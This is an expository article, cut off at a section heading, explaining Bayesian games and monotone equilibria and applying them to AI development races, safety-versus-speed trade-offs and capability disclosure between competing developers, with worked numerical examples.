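# Monotone equilibria in AI races with private information, and what they imply for capability disclosure

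## What is a race with private information, and what is a monotone strategy?

An AI race is a competition in which several developers, either companies or states, try to be first to build some powerful AI system. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Most of their models centre on a trade-off between speed and safety, because staff and computing power used to get there first cannot also be used for testing and precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how competing firms divide resources between the two in equilibrium. They find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

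A race has private information when developers know things that their rivals can only guess at. In a race between two AI developers, each knows roughly how good its own researchers are, how much computing power it has and how its last training run went, but it knows the other only through press releases, rumours and perhaps a benchmark score. Each must decide how much care to give up for speed, and the sensible choice depends on how far along its rival is, which it can't see. A developer has little reason to skip a safety test if its rival is far behind, but skipping the test might decide the race if the two are level.

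### Types, priors and equilibrium

In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games with private information, which game theorists now call Bayesian games. He treated private information as if chance had drawn a *type* for each player before play began. A player's type is whatever it privately knows before acting, such as a developer's capability or its evidence of danger. The *prior* is the probability distribution from which chance draws the types, and in the standard version every player knows it. Each player sees its own type, works out how likely the other players' possible types are, and acts.

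A *pure strategy* is a rule that assigns one action to each of a developer's possible types, for example "rush if strong, take care if weak". (Under a mixed strategy, the developer may choose between actions at random.) A set of pure strategies, one for each developer, is a *pure-strategy Bayesian equilibrium* if no developer, whatever its type, can expect to do better by acting differently, given its beliefs about its rivals and the strategies they follow.

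The following small example uses arbitrary numbers, but its arithmetic is typical. Two developers are each strong or weak with equal probability, independently of each other, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. Rushing gains a developer 2 if the rival is careful and 6 if the rival also rushes. Accidents and rework reduce that gain by 3 for a strong developer and by 5 for a weak one, whose staff catch fewer of the mistakes made in haste.

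| Net gain from rushing | Rival is careful | Rival rushes | Rival rushes only if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 2 − 3 = −1 | 6 − 3 = +3 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
| Weak developer | 2 − 5 = −3 | 6 − 5 = +1 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

Suppose each developer expects the other to rush if strong and take care if weak. The rival then rushes with probability one half, so the expected gain from rushing is 4, as in the last column. With that gain, a strong developer wants to rush and a weak one does not, as each expected of the other, so this is an equilibrium. There are other equilibria too. If everybody expects everybody to rush, both types rush, and if everybody expects care, both types take care.

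The equilibrium also depends on the prior. If the probability of being strong is p instead of one half, the expected gain in the last column becomes 2 + 4p, and the equilibrium that separates strong from weak developers exists only when p is between 1/4 and 3/4. Above 3/4, a weak developer rushes too because it thinks its rival is very likely to rush.

### Monotone strategies

A strategy is *monotone* if it never assigns a lower action to a higher type. With strong ranked above weak and rushing above care, "rush if strong, take care if weak" is monotone. So are "always rush" and "always take care", because the definition allows both types to take the same action. "Take care if strong, rush if weak" is not monotone, and no equilibrium of the example contains it. Both types gain the same amount from rushing, whatever they believe about the rival, and the strong type loses less by it, so whenever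 a weak developer wants to rush, a strong one does too. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) bases a general existence theorem on a condition of this sort.

Monotone play matters here because it makes inference possible. Someone who learns that a developer is more capable than they thought can conclude that it will act at least as high as they had expected, and someone who sees a high action can raise their estimate of the capability behind it. Athey makes a similar point about data: equilibria in monotone strategies can have empirical implications that do not follow when players randomise or use non-monotone rules. Imagine instead a race in which middling developers sprint while the weakest and the strongest take their time. News that a rival is stronger than expected could then mean that it will speed up or that it will slow down,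 and nobody could tell which without knowing exactly where it stood. (Monotone play is no guarantee that a disclosure is informative, though. If both types always rush, learning a rival's type reveals nothing new about what it will do.)

### Complements and substitutes

How a developer should respond to a rival's action depends on whether their actions are *strategic complements* or *strategic substitutes*, terms that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). Actions are complements if a rival's higher action makes one's own higher action more attractive, and substitutes if it makes it less attractive. For smooth payoffs, Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, express the distinction as the sign of a cross-derivative. If u₁ is developer 1's payoff and a₁ and a₂ are the two developers' actions, then ∂²u₁/∂a₁∂a₂ is at least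 zero for complements and at most zero for substitutes. The classic example of complements is price competition between firms with similar but not identical products, and a typical example of substitutes is two firms choosing how much to produce.

Rushing was a complement in the example because it brought a gain of 6 against a rushing rival and only 2 against a careful one. If we swap the two figures, rushing brings the larger gain against a careful rival. The expected gain against a rival that rushes only if strong is still 4, and "rush if strong, take care if weak" is still an equilibrium, so an outside observer would see the same behaviour in both versions.

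But if one developer proves before anyone acts that it is strong, and then rushes as before, its rival's average gain from rushing is no longer 4. It rises to 6 with the original numbers, so even a weak rival rushes, and falls to 2 with the swapped numbers, so even a strong rival takes care. In both versions, rushing is still the best choice for the developer that made the disclosure. The same disclosure under the same monotone rule can therefore lead a rival either to rush or to take care, depending on the numbers.

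Monotone equilibria can exist with or without complementarity. As Vives and Vravosinos explain, one group of results relies on complementarity and on beliefs about rivals that rise with one's own type, while Athey's approach does not require complementarity. It is also not obvious whether AI developers' incentives favor moving early or waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

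### How performance turns into victory

A model of a race also has to specify how much a lead is worth. Economists do this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey the common forms and list patent and technology races among their uses. In the ratio form the odds depend on one side's effort divided by the other's. In the logistic form they depend on the difference. If k₁ and k₂ are the two developers' performances, the logistic form is

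P(developer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has the same chance of winning whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5, 88% at m = 20 and practically always at m = 100. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes winner-takes-all, and the slightest lead is enough to win. One way to derive the formula is to add random luck, drawn from an extreme value distribution, to each side's performance and let the higher total win, in which case high decisiveness means that luck plays a small part.

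Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use this function and illustrate decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast the time remaining with some accuracy, and they judge that decisiveness had risen considerably.

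Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, made the original case for using differences. Under the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything if its opponent invests anything, which he thought a poor description of many real conflicts. Under the logistic form, the weaker side still has some chance of winning. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side invests about 66, and the second invests nothing but still wins 6.7% of the time.

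His analysis also shows that a contest need not be a game of pure complements or pure substitutes. A contestant's best reply can rise in step with the opponent's effort up to a critical point, then drop to zero because giving up is better than keeping pace.

### The safety race

The safety race combines these pieces in a model of AI development. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced it in *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. They allowed any number of teams, and the best performer was certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adapted the model to two states using the logistic function, and their notation is more convenient.

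Chance gives each developer a *capability* x, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The developer then chooses a level of *safety* s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows it down one for one, so its *performance* is

k = x − s.

Whoever wins the race deploys its system. With probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, the system works. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster that hits everyone. A disaster is worth 0 to each developer and winning safely is worth 1, so the winner's expected payoff is s. The loser's is (1 − η) times the winner's safety. The parameter η is *enmity*, the amount a developer loses when a rival wins safely instead of itself. At η = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Developer 1's expected payoff before the outcome of the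 race is therefore

P₁s₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − η)s₂,

where P₁ is its probability of winning.

A developer that is behind can be tempted to cut safety to win, even though this makes disaster more likely. In a winner-takes-all race with enmity at 0.5, developer 1 has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.7, so its performance is 0.1. Developer 2 has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.6, so its performance is 0. Developer 1 wins, the probability of disaster is 0.3, and developer 2's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If developer 2 instead cuts its safety to 0.49, its performance rises to 0.11 and it wins. Its expected payoff rises to 0.49, but the probability of disaster rises to 0.51. With enmity at only 0.2, developer 2 would not make this cut, because losing would give it an expected payoff of 0.56.

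The remaining parameter, μ, determines how much capability matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes μ as the difficulty of developing transformative AI relative to the difficulty of achieving full safety. Abandoning every precaution can add at most 1 to a developer's performance. The average gap in capability between two developers is μ/3, so at μ = 6 it is 2, which is too large for the weaker developer to close by cutting safety. At μ = 0.3 the average gap is 0.1, and a modest cut in safety is enough to overcome it.

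"Higher action" could mean more safety or more performance. A given developer can raise one only by lowering the other, but one developer can be both safer and better-performing than another. For example, a developer with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 outperforms one with capability 0.5 and safety 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues assume that performance rises with capability, but that alone does not imply that safety does.

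### Who knows what

Armstrong and colleagues examined the race under three assumptions about information. In the *no-information* setting, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. They argue that this came close to describing AI research when they wrote, because organisations had a clear idea of their resources but very little idea of how hard AI would be or which routes led there. In the *private* setting, each developer knows its own capability but only the prior distribution of its rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which worked in closed cities that most maps left out. In the *public* setting, everyone knows every capability, either because developers demonstrate it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or because espionage makes secrets impossible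 to keep. Only the private setting calls for a Bayesian equilibrium. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is the same idea without hidden types, and it is enough for the other two settings, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes.

A *disclosure policy* is a rule for who learns what about a developer's type, and when. The three settings are its simplest cases. The race moves from no information to private information when developers start to measure their own capability and keep the results to themselves, and from private to public information if they publish those results. The probability of disaster can differ between settings, so before requiring publication, a regulator would want to know whether it raises or lowers that probability. When more capable developers reliably choose higher actions, rivals can at least learn clearly from published results what to expect. It remains open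 whether that regularity also determines if the race becomes safer, or whether the answer depends on how rivals respond.

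## When does a more capable developer always choose a higher action?

In the earlier example, the strong developer was always at least as keen to rush as the weak one because it lost less by rushing. This was easy to check with two types and two actions. With a whole range of capabilities and efforts, we need a more general condition to ensure that greater capability never makes a developer less keen to choose a higher effort. The condition must also allow an equilibrium to exist.

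### The single-crossing condition

Hold the strategies of a developer's rivals fixed, and let U(a, t) be its expected payoff when its type is t and its action is a. The payoff has the *single-crossing property* if, for every pair of actions a′ > a and every pair of types t′ > t,

U(a′, t) − U(a, t) ≥ 0 implies U(a′, t′) − U(a, t′) ≥ 0,

and if the implication also holds with both signs changed to >. The *single-crossing condition* (SCC) of Athey is that every player's expected payoff has this property whenever all the other players use monotone strategies.

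Under this condition, as the type rises, the gain from the higher action can change from negative to positive but never back. The gain doesn't have to grow steadily. Gains of −2, 5 and 3 for three successively higher types satisfy the condition, while gains of −2, 5 and −1 violate it. When the condition holds, a player facing monotone rivals has at least one monotone best reply. There may also be non-monotone best replies, because types that are indifferent between two actions can choose either one.

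The SCC differs from strategic complementarity, which concerns how a given type of developer responds when rivals' strategies change. The SCC compares different types of one developer, holding rivals' strategies fixed. In a *supermodular game*, actions are complements across players (and so are the parts of each player's own action, if it has several). Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, count arms races and R&D competition among such games. Supermodular games have equilibria in pure strategies, but the definition doesn't require those strategies to rise with type.

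A player's action can increase with its type even when players' actions are not complements. *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny, 2011) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders who value the object more bid more, but their bids are not complements. If a rival with a high valuation starts to bid slightly more, a bidder may raise its own bid to keep up. If the rival bids much more, the bidder may do better to lower its bid, win less often and keep a larger surplus when it does win.

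### Why a monotone equilibrium exists

Athey's proof starts with the case of finitely many actions. A monotone strategy is then a step function, fully described by its *jump points*, the types at which the developer moves up to the next action. With efforts 0, 1 and 2, the jump points (0.2, 0.3) mean effort 0 below type 0.2, effort 1 between 0.2 and 0.3, and effort 2 above 0.3. What a developer does exactly at a jump point doesn't matter, because Athey assumes that no single type has positive probability.

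The next step uses single crossing to show that the set of optimal jump vectors is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two optimal vectors is also optimal. Suppose (0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.8) are both best replies. Their average is (0.45, 0.55), which assigns effort 1 to type 0.5, although the first staircase gives that type effort 2 and the second gives it effort 0. Effort 2 is optimal for type 0.5 because the first staircase is a best reply, so if effort 1 were not optimal, type 0.5 would strictly prefer 2 to 1. By single crossing, type 0.75 would then strictly prefer 2 to 1 as well. But the second staircase is also a best reply, and it gives type 0.75 effort 1. So effort 1 must be optimal for type 0.5.

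Convexity lets us apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Consider the map that takes a profile of jump vectors, one for each developer, and returns all the profiles that are best replies to it. The possible profiles form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each profile has at least one best reply, its best replies form a convex set, and a small shift in a rival's jump points changes expected payoffs only slightly. Kakutani's theorem therefore guarantees a profile that is among its own best replies, and that profile is a monotone equilibrium.

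Athey extends the argument to a continuum of actions by dividing the range of actions into ever finer grids and taking a monotone equilibrium on each. Because these equilibrium strategies are monotone functions with common bounds, Helly's selection theorem guarantees that a subsequence converges to another monotone function, which is not guaranteed for arbitrary functions. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium. Mathematicians have constructed games with a continuum of actions and no pure-strategy equilibrium, but Athey notes that the known examples violate the SCC.

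Winner-takes-all races need one more argument, since payoffs jump when one developer overtakes another. The danger is that the limiting strategies might pile up on a single action. Suppose that a tenth of each developer's types ended up at an effort of exactly 3. On a fine enough grid, nearly all those types would choose efforts very close to 3, and any of them could edge slightly above 3 and beat almost the whole tenth for next to no extra cost. They would not have been playing best replies, so no such pile-up can occur. (Athey must also rule out cases in which these types would rather lose than win, which is a real possibility in auctions but not in a race for a prize that everybody wants.)

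The construction can also be used to compute equilibria, though it is not guaranteed to work. In Athey's numerical trials, repeatedly replacing each strategy with its best reply did not appear to converge, but moving each strategy only part of the way toward its best reply in each round worked in a number of examples.

### A race in effort

A simple race shows how little the condition can require. Each developer has a capability t above 0 and at most 1, independent of the others' capabilities, and chooses an effort e. Its payoff is

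v·P(e) − c(e)/t,

where v is the value of winning, P(e) is its probability of winning given the rivals' strategies, and c is a cost that rises with effort. Capability makes effort cheaper: a developer with t = 0.5 pays twice as much for the same effort as one with t = 1.

The gain from raising effort from e to e′ is

v[P(e′) − P(e)] − [c(e′) − c(e)]/t.

The first part is the same for every type. With independent capabilities, a developer learns nothing about its rivals from its own type, so a given action gives it the same chance of winning whatever its type. The second part is a cost that shrinks as t grows. The gain therefore rises with t, and if it is zero for one type, it is positive for every higher type. This argument doesn't depend on the contest success function, so the condition holds at any level of decisiveness. It also doesn't require rivals to play monotone strategies, so every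 best reply is monotone whatever the rivals do, and every equilibrium is monotone too.

Suppose v = 10 and a developer chooses between two efforts that cost 1/t and 3/t. If the lower effort wins 40% of the time and the higher one 70%, the gain from choosing the higher effort is 3 − 2/t, so developers with t above 2/3 choose it. If a change in rivals' behaviour cuts the 70% to 65%, the gain becomes 2.5 − 2/t and the threshold rises to 0.8. The threshold depends on the rivals' strategies and the success function, but the developers who choose the higher effort are always the more capable ones.

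As in Hirshleifer's contests, effort here can be a complement or a substitute, depending on which developer is ahead. Under the logistic success function, a developer's marginal gain from effort is greatest when the two sides are level. A rival's extra effort therefore raises the marginal gain for a developer that is ahead and lowers it for one that is behind.

When the contest is winner-takes-all, two developers compete, c(e) = e and all capabilities up to 1 are equally likely, a developer of type t chooses effort vt²/2 in equilibrium. If the rival follows this rule and a developer of type t copies the effort of type s, the developer wins with probability s and bears a cost of vs²/(2t). Its expected payoff is therefore v(s − s²/(2t)), which is greatest at s = t. With v = 10, types 0.4, 0.8 and 1 choose efforts of 0.8, 3.2 and 5. This contest is equivalent to an *all-pay auction*, in which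 losers pay their bids too. Athey's theorem covers such auctions when values are independent, even if the bidders differ in their payoffs and priors, and Athey notes that economists have used them to model arms races.

This depends on how capability enters the payoff. Suppose capability gives a developer a head start t instead of making effort less burdensome, so that performance is t + e and effort e reduces every developer's payoff by e. The rival's performance is known to be 1, matching it is enough to win, and winning is worth 0.6. A developer with t = 0.2 would need an effort of 0.8, so it gives up. One with t = 0.5 makes an effort of 0.5, and one with t = 0.9 needs only 0.1. Single crossing fails for effort, since the middle developer works hardest. But performance, at 0.2, 1 and 1, never falls as capability rises. Whether more capable developers choose higher actions can therefore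 depend on whether we treat effort or performance as the action.

### A game with no pure equilibrium

Athey illustrates what the SCC excludes with a version of matching pennies from Radner and Rosenthal (1982). Two players each choose low or high. If their choices match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise nobody pays. In an AI race, player 1 could be a follower that gains by pursuing the same technical approach as the leader, and player 2 could be the leader, which loses when that happens. Types don't affect payoffs, but each player's type gives it information about the other's, because player 1's type is never above player 2's. All pairs of types between 0 and 1 that respect this order are equally likely.

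Suppose player 1 uses a monotone strategy, playing high if its type is above 0.3 and low otherwise. A player 2 of type 0.5 knows that player 1's type is between 0 and 0.5. That type is probably below 0.3, so player 1 will probably play low, and player 2, who wants a mismatch, plays high. If player 2's type is above 0.6, player 1 will probably play high, so player 2 plays low. Player 2's best reply to a rising strategy is therefore a falling one, which violates the SCC. Player 1 would then want to play high below 0.2 and low above it, which would change player 2's best reply again. Player 1 wants to mirror any pure strategy of player 2, and player 2 wants to reverse any pure strategy of player 1, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, monotone or not.

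The conflict of interest causes the failure in the original game only because the two players' types are dependent. If the types are independent, a player's type affects neither its payoff nor its beliefs about the other player, so the gain from playing high is the same for all its types and the SCC holds trivially. Athey's theorem then guarantees a monotone equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, each player plays high when its type is above 0.5, so each faces an opponent who is equally likely to play high or low, and neither can gain by switching.

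### What the theorem leaves open

The independent version of matching pennies also has an equilibrium in which both players play high when their types are *below* 0.5. The SCC guarantees at least one monotone equilibrium, but there may be others in which actions fall with type or alternately rise and fall. Treating every observed high action as a sign of high capability requires a stronger property, such as the effort race's, where best replies are monotone however the rival plays. Athey extended the approach to strategies that change direction a limited number of times, but this requires stronger assumptions, for example that nearly every type has a single best action.

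A monotone equilibrium also need not be a good one. In the winner-takes-all effort race with v = 10, a developer of type t has an expected payoff of 5t. If neither developer made any effort and a coin toss decided the winner, each would have an expected payoff of 5. Every type below 1 is therefore worse off in the monotone equilibrium than under the coin toss. On average, the two developers' combined effort uses up half the value of the prize.

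Uniqueness is missing too. All three equilibria of the rush-or-care example are monotone, yet they differ enormously in how much rushing takes place.

### The range of equilibria

Races with complements are games of strategic complementarities. Vives and Van Zandt, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, prove that such games have a greatest and a least equilibrium, each monotone in type, under conditions that Vives (2007) sets out in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*. Payoffs must be supermodular in a player's own actions, with complementarity between players. A higher type, whether the player's own or a rival's, must make a higher action more attractive to the player. A higher type must also not make a player expect lower types in its rivals, which holds when types are independent. Any non-monotone equilibria lie between the greatest and least equilibria.

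The proof constructs the greatest and least equilibria. If all developers start at their highest possible strategy and repeatedly switch to their largest best reply, their strategies fall until they reach the greatest equilibrium. If they instead start at their lowest strategy and switch to their smallest best reply, their strategies rise to the least equilibrium. In the rush-or-care example, both procedures stop immediately because everyone rushing and everyone taking care are already equilibria. If a rival's higher action always hurts a developer, as it usually does in a race, every developer prefers the least equilibrium to all the others.

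Vives also shows that the greatest and least equilibria both rise when players come to expect higher types in their rivals. In a race with complements, disclosing that rivals are stronger than expected therefore raises both equilibria. The result does not determine which equilibrium the developers will play, and it does not carry over to races with substitutes.

*The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2007) gives a condition for a unique equilibrium without requiring complementarity. Let φ₁ be the lowest rate at which a player's gain from a higher action rises with their own type, and φ₂ the most that gain can change per unit of change in the rivals' strategies. If a rival's threshold shifts, the player's own threshold has to shift by at most φ₂/φ₁ times as much to restore indifference. When φ₂ < φ₁, each round of replies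 therefore shrinks any difference between two sets of strategies, so the replies converge to a single equilibrium, which is monotone.

The rush-or-care example can be extended to show this. Suppose types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and rushing again yields 2 against a careful rival and 6 against a rushing one.

| Cost of rushing for type t | Effect of own type (φ₁) | Effect of rival's threshold (φ₂) | Equilibria |
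|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 2t | 2 | 4 | All rush; none rush; types above 0.5 rush |
| 7 − 6t | 6 | 4 | Types above 0.5 rush |

The average cost is 4 in both rows, but in the second row the weakest developer faces a cost of 7 and won't rush even if its rival certainly will. The strongest faces a cost of 1 and rushes whatever its rival does. Because of these two cases, the second row has no equilibrium in which every developer does the same thing.

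Mason and Valentinyi's sufficient condition on payoffs and beliefs is δ > ιω + νκ. Here δ measures how strongly a developer's type affects its gain from a higher action, ω and κ are upper bounds on how much its own action and its rivals' actions matter, ι measures how much its type reveals about theirs, and ν is the maximum density of the type distribution. If types are independent, ι is zero and the condition becomes δ > νκ. A race between closely matched developers has a high ν because their types fall in a narrow band, so such a race is the most likely to have several equilibria. A race that fails the condition may still have only one equilibrium.

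Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, develop the same shrinking argument for smooth payoffs that curve strongly in a player's own action. They also bound how far the equilibrium moves when the prior is slightly wrong. This bound would help applied work on AI races, where any prior over capabilities is a rough guess.

### Capability with several parts

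So far capability has been a single number, but a real developer has researchers, computing power, data and unpublished methods, and chooses how to deploy each. *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's theorem to types and actions with several components. Single crossing must still hold, and the components of a player's own action must also complement one another, a condition called quasi-supermodularity. Roughly, if hiring more researchers benefits a developer when its computing budget is small, it must still do so when the budget is large.

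Reny found a more flexible proof. A strategy is a best reply if it gives almost every type an optimal action, so using one best reply for types above a cutoff and another for types below it also gives a best reply. Reny uses the largest monotone best reply above the cutoff and any other monotone best reply below it, which keeps the combination monotone. Moving the cutoff from the top type to the bottom one gradually turns any monotone best reply into the largest. A set that can be shrunk to a point in this way is *contractible*, and a stronger fixed-point theorem than Kakutani's requires only that property. The proof therefore no longer needs single crossing for convexity. It needs only a weaker version, to ensure that monotone best replies exist.

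When a developer's type has several components, "more capable" needs a definition. The usual one ranks a developer above another only if it is at least as good in every respect. If one developer has more computing power and the other has better algorithms, neither ranks above the other, and a monotone equilibrium implies nothing about which will choose the higher action. Reny's theorem allows other rankings, and the choice of ranking can determine whether a monotone equilibrium exists. McAdams constructed an auction with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone equilibrium under the usual ranking, but Reny showed that auctions of this kind do have one under a ranking that accounts for the bidders' risk aversion. In another of Reny's applications, firms' prices rise with their private costs but not necessarily with their private information about demand. Similarly, disclosing one part of a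 developer's type could allow a clear inference about its behaviour when disclosing another part would not.

### Monotone equilibria in dominated actions

Some monotone equilibria are implausible. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) describes an auction in which the winner pays its own bid and all bids are whole numbers. The first bidder values the object at between 0 and 5, and the second at between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, the first always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Both strategies are trivially monotone because they are constant. But a bid of 5 can never bring the first bidder a profit, and a bid of 0 would do at least as well in every case and better in some, so the bid of 5 is *weakly dominated*. It can be part of an equilibrium only because the first bidder is sure to lose.

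An equilibrium is *admissible* if almost no type uses a weakly dominated action. One might hope that whenever the standard conditions hold, at least one monotone equilibrium is admissible. He and colleagues show that this is false with a two-player game in which each action has two components, each either 0 or 1. The game satisfies single crossing and quasi-supermodularity, and it has a monotone equilibrium in which player 1 chooses (0,0) below type 0.8 and (1,1) above it. An even mixture of (0,1) and (1,0) weakly dominates both of those actions. If player 1 restricts itself to (0,1) and (1,0), neither of which ranks above the other, a monotone strategy has to stick to one of them for almost all types. Then the replies go round in a circle:

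- If player 1 chooses (0,1), player 2 prefers (0,1).
- If player 2 chooses (0,1), player 1 prefers (1,0).
- If player 1 chooses (1,0), player 2 prefers (0,0).
- If player 2 chooses (0,0), player 1 prefers (0,1) again.

They fix this by strengthening both assumptions. The gain from a higher action must never fall as type rises, a property called *increasing differences*, instead of merely crossing zero once. Payoffs must also be fully supermodular in a player's own action, which is automatic when the action is a single number. A monotone equilibrium then exists that is admissible and also *perfect*, meaning that each player's action remains a best reply when rivals make certain small, rare mistakes.

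Their second example shows why requiring the gain to cross zero only once is too weak, even with two actions and independent types. If player 2 switches to its higher action at type x, a player 1 of type t gains (7/4 − 2x)(1 + x/6 − 2t/3) from choosing its own higher action. The second factor is always positive, so all of player 1's types agree on which action is better, and single crossing holds. The only monotone equilibrium has x = 7/8, where the gain is exactly zero for every type of player 1. If player 2 occasionally errs, player 1's types are no longer indifferent, and low types prefer the higher action while high types prefer the lower one.

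The effort race, by contrast, has a monotone equilibrium that is also perfect if there are finitely many effort levels or the success function is continuous, like the logistic. This is because effort is a single number, and the gain from more of it rises steadily with capability t, since the extra cost is divided by t.

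## What changes when developers' capabilities are correlated?

In the effort race, a developer's type determined its costs but gave it no information about its rivals. But real developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same published methods and hire one another's staff. A developer whose latest training run has gone unusually well may therefore suspect that its rival's has too.

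In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much developers share by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability. Thanks to progress shared across the field, a given score took 7.5 times less computing power in late 2024 than in early 2023. Techniques specific to one company explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. But they also found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold, so some of what a developer learns from a good result applies only to that model, not to its rivals. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that every developer benefits from all hardware and algorithmic gains, but calls this a simplification, because a frontier company may be able to keep some innovations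 to itself.

Shared progress makes private information correlated only if the size of the progress is uncertain. If everybody knows how much faster the new chips are, everybody revises the prior in the same way, and a developer learns nothing more about its rivals from its own type. Correlation arises when, for example, two developers adopt the same method and each privately learns how well it works. Scarcity can make the correlation negative. If two developers compete for a fixed supply of chips, the one that secures an unusually large share can infer that its rival is short of them. Most of the theory assumes positive correlation.

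### Affiliation

Suppose that two developers adopt the same new training method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, each developer independently turns out strong with probability 3/4. If it is bad, the probability is only 1/4. Averaging the two cases gives these joint probabilities:

| | Rival is strong | Rival is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is strong** | 5/16 | 3/16 |
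| **Developer is weak** | 3/16 | 5/16 |

A strong developer has a strong rival with probability 5/8, and a weak developer has one with probability 3/8.

Write f(HL) for the probability that the first developer is strong (H, for high) and the second weak (L, for low), and so on. The two types are *affiliated* if

f(HH)·f(LL) ≥ f(HL)·f(LH).

Here the left side is 25/256 and the right side is 9/256, so the types are affiliated. Independent types also count as affiliated, because the two sides are then equal.

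The general definition covers any number of developers and types. Take any two lists of types, z and z′, with one entry per developer. Let z ∨ z′ be the list made of the larger entry in each position, and z ∧ z′ the list made of the smaller. Types are affiliated if their joint density satisfies

f(z ∨ z′)·f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z)·f(z′)

for every such pair. A non-negative function with this property is *log-supermodular*, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums and produces the definition of a supermodular function. The economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber coined the term "affiliation" in 1982, according to *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions*.

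When each developer has two possible types, affiliation only means that the correlation isn't negative, but with three types it requires more. Suppose both developers are weak with probability 0.3 and both are strong with probability 0.3. Otherwise exactly one is middling, and each of the four possible combinations has probability 0.1. If we score the types 0, 1 and 2, they have a high correlation of 0.75. But they aren't affiliated. Affiliation requires the probability that both are weak times the probability that both are middling to be at least as large as the product of the probabilities of the two combinations with one weak and one middling developer. The first product is zero, because the developers are never both middling, and the second is 0.01.

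### Athey's theorems for affiliated types

Athey gives two sets of conditions on payoffs, either of which implies the single-crossing condition when types are affiliated. In her Theorem 3, each developer's payoff is supermodular in all developers' actions, and also in its own action and each developer's type, so actions are complements and a higher type never makes a higher action less attractive. In Theorem 4, payoffs are non-negative and log-supermodular in all actions and types together. Under either set of conditions, a monotone equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions or payoffs are continuous.

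In the argument for Theorem 3, affiliation means that when a developer's type is higher, higher rival types are more likely. Rivals use monotone strategies, so higher types lead them to take higher actions. Actions are complements, so these higher rival actions increase the developer's gain from raising its own. This adds to any direct effect of the developer's own type on that gain.

In the rush-or-care example, correlation strengthens a strong developer's incentive to rush and a weak developer's incentive to take care. When types are independent and the rival rushes only if strong, the net gain from rushing is +1 for a strong developer and −1 for a weak one. With the correlated types in the table above, a strong developer expects its rival to rush with probability 5/8, and its net gain rises to +1.5. A weak developer's net gain falls to −1.5.

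Theorem 3 holds under a weaker condition than full affiliation. Athey notes that it is enough if a higher type for one developer makes it more likely that its rivals' types lie above any given level. The three-type example meets this condition. A rival is strong with probability 0 if the developer is weak, 0.5 if it is middling and 0.75 if it is strong, and the probability that the rival is at least middling also rises with the developer's type. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2016) uses a similar form of positive dependence to obtain monotone equilibria in games with two actions and complementary payoffs.

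Theorem 4 suits payoffs that are products of several terms, because multiplying log-supermodular functions gives another log-supermodular function. Athey's example is price competition between firms that sell different goods and have privately known costs. A firm's profit is its margin times its demand, and under many common demand functions, a firm with higher costs charges a higher price in equilibrium.

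Neither theorem covers the effort race. Theorem 3 does not apply because effort in that race is not always a complement, and Theorem 4 does not apply because a developer that spends effort and loses has a negative payoff.

### Reversing one developer's actions

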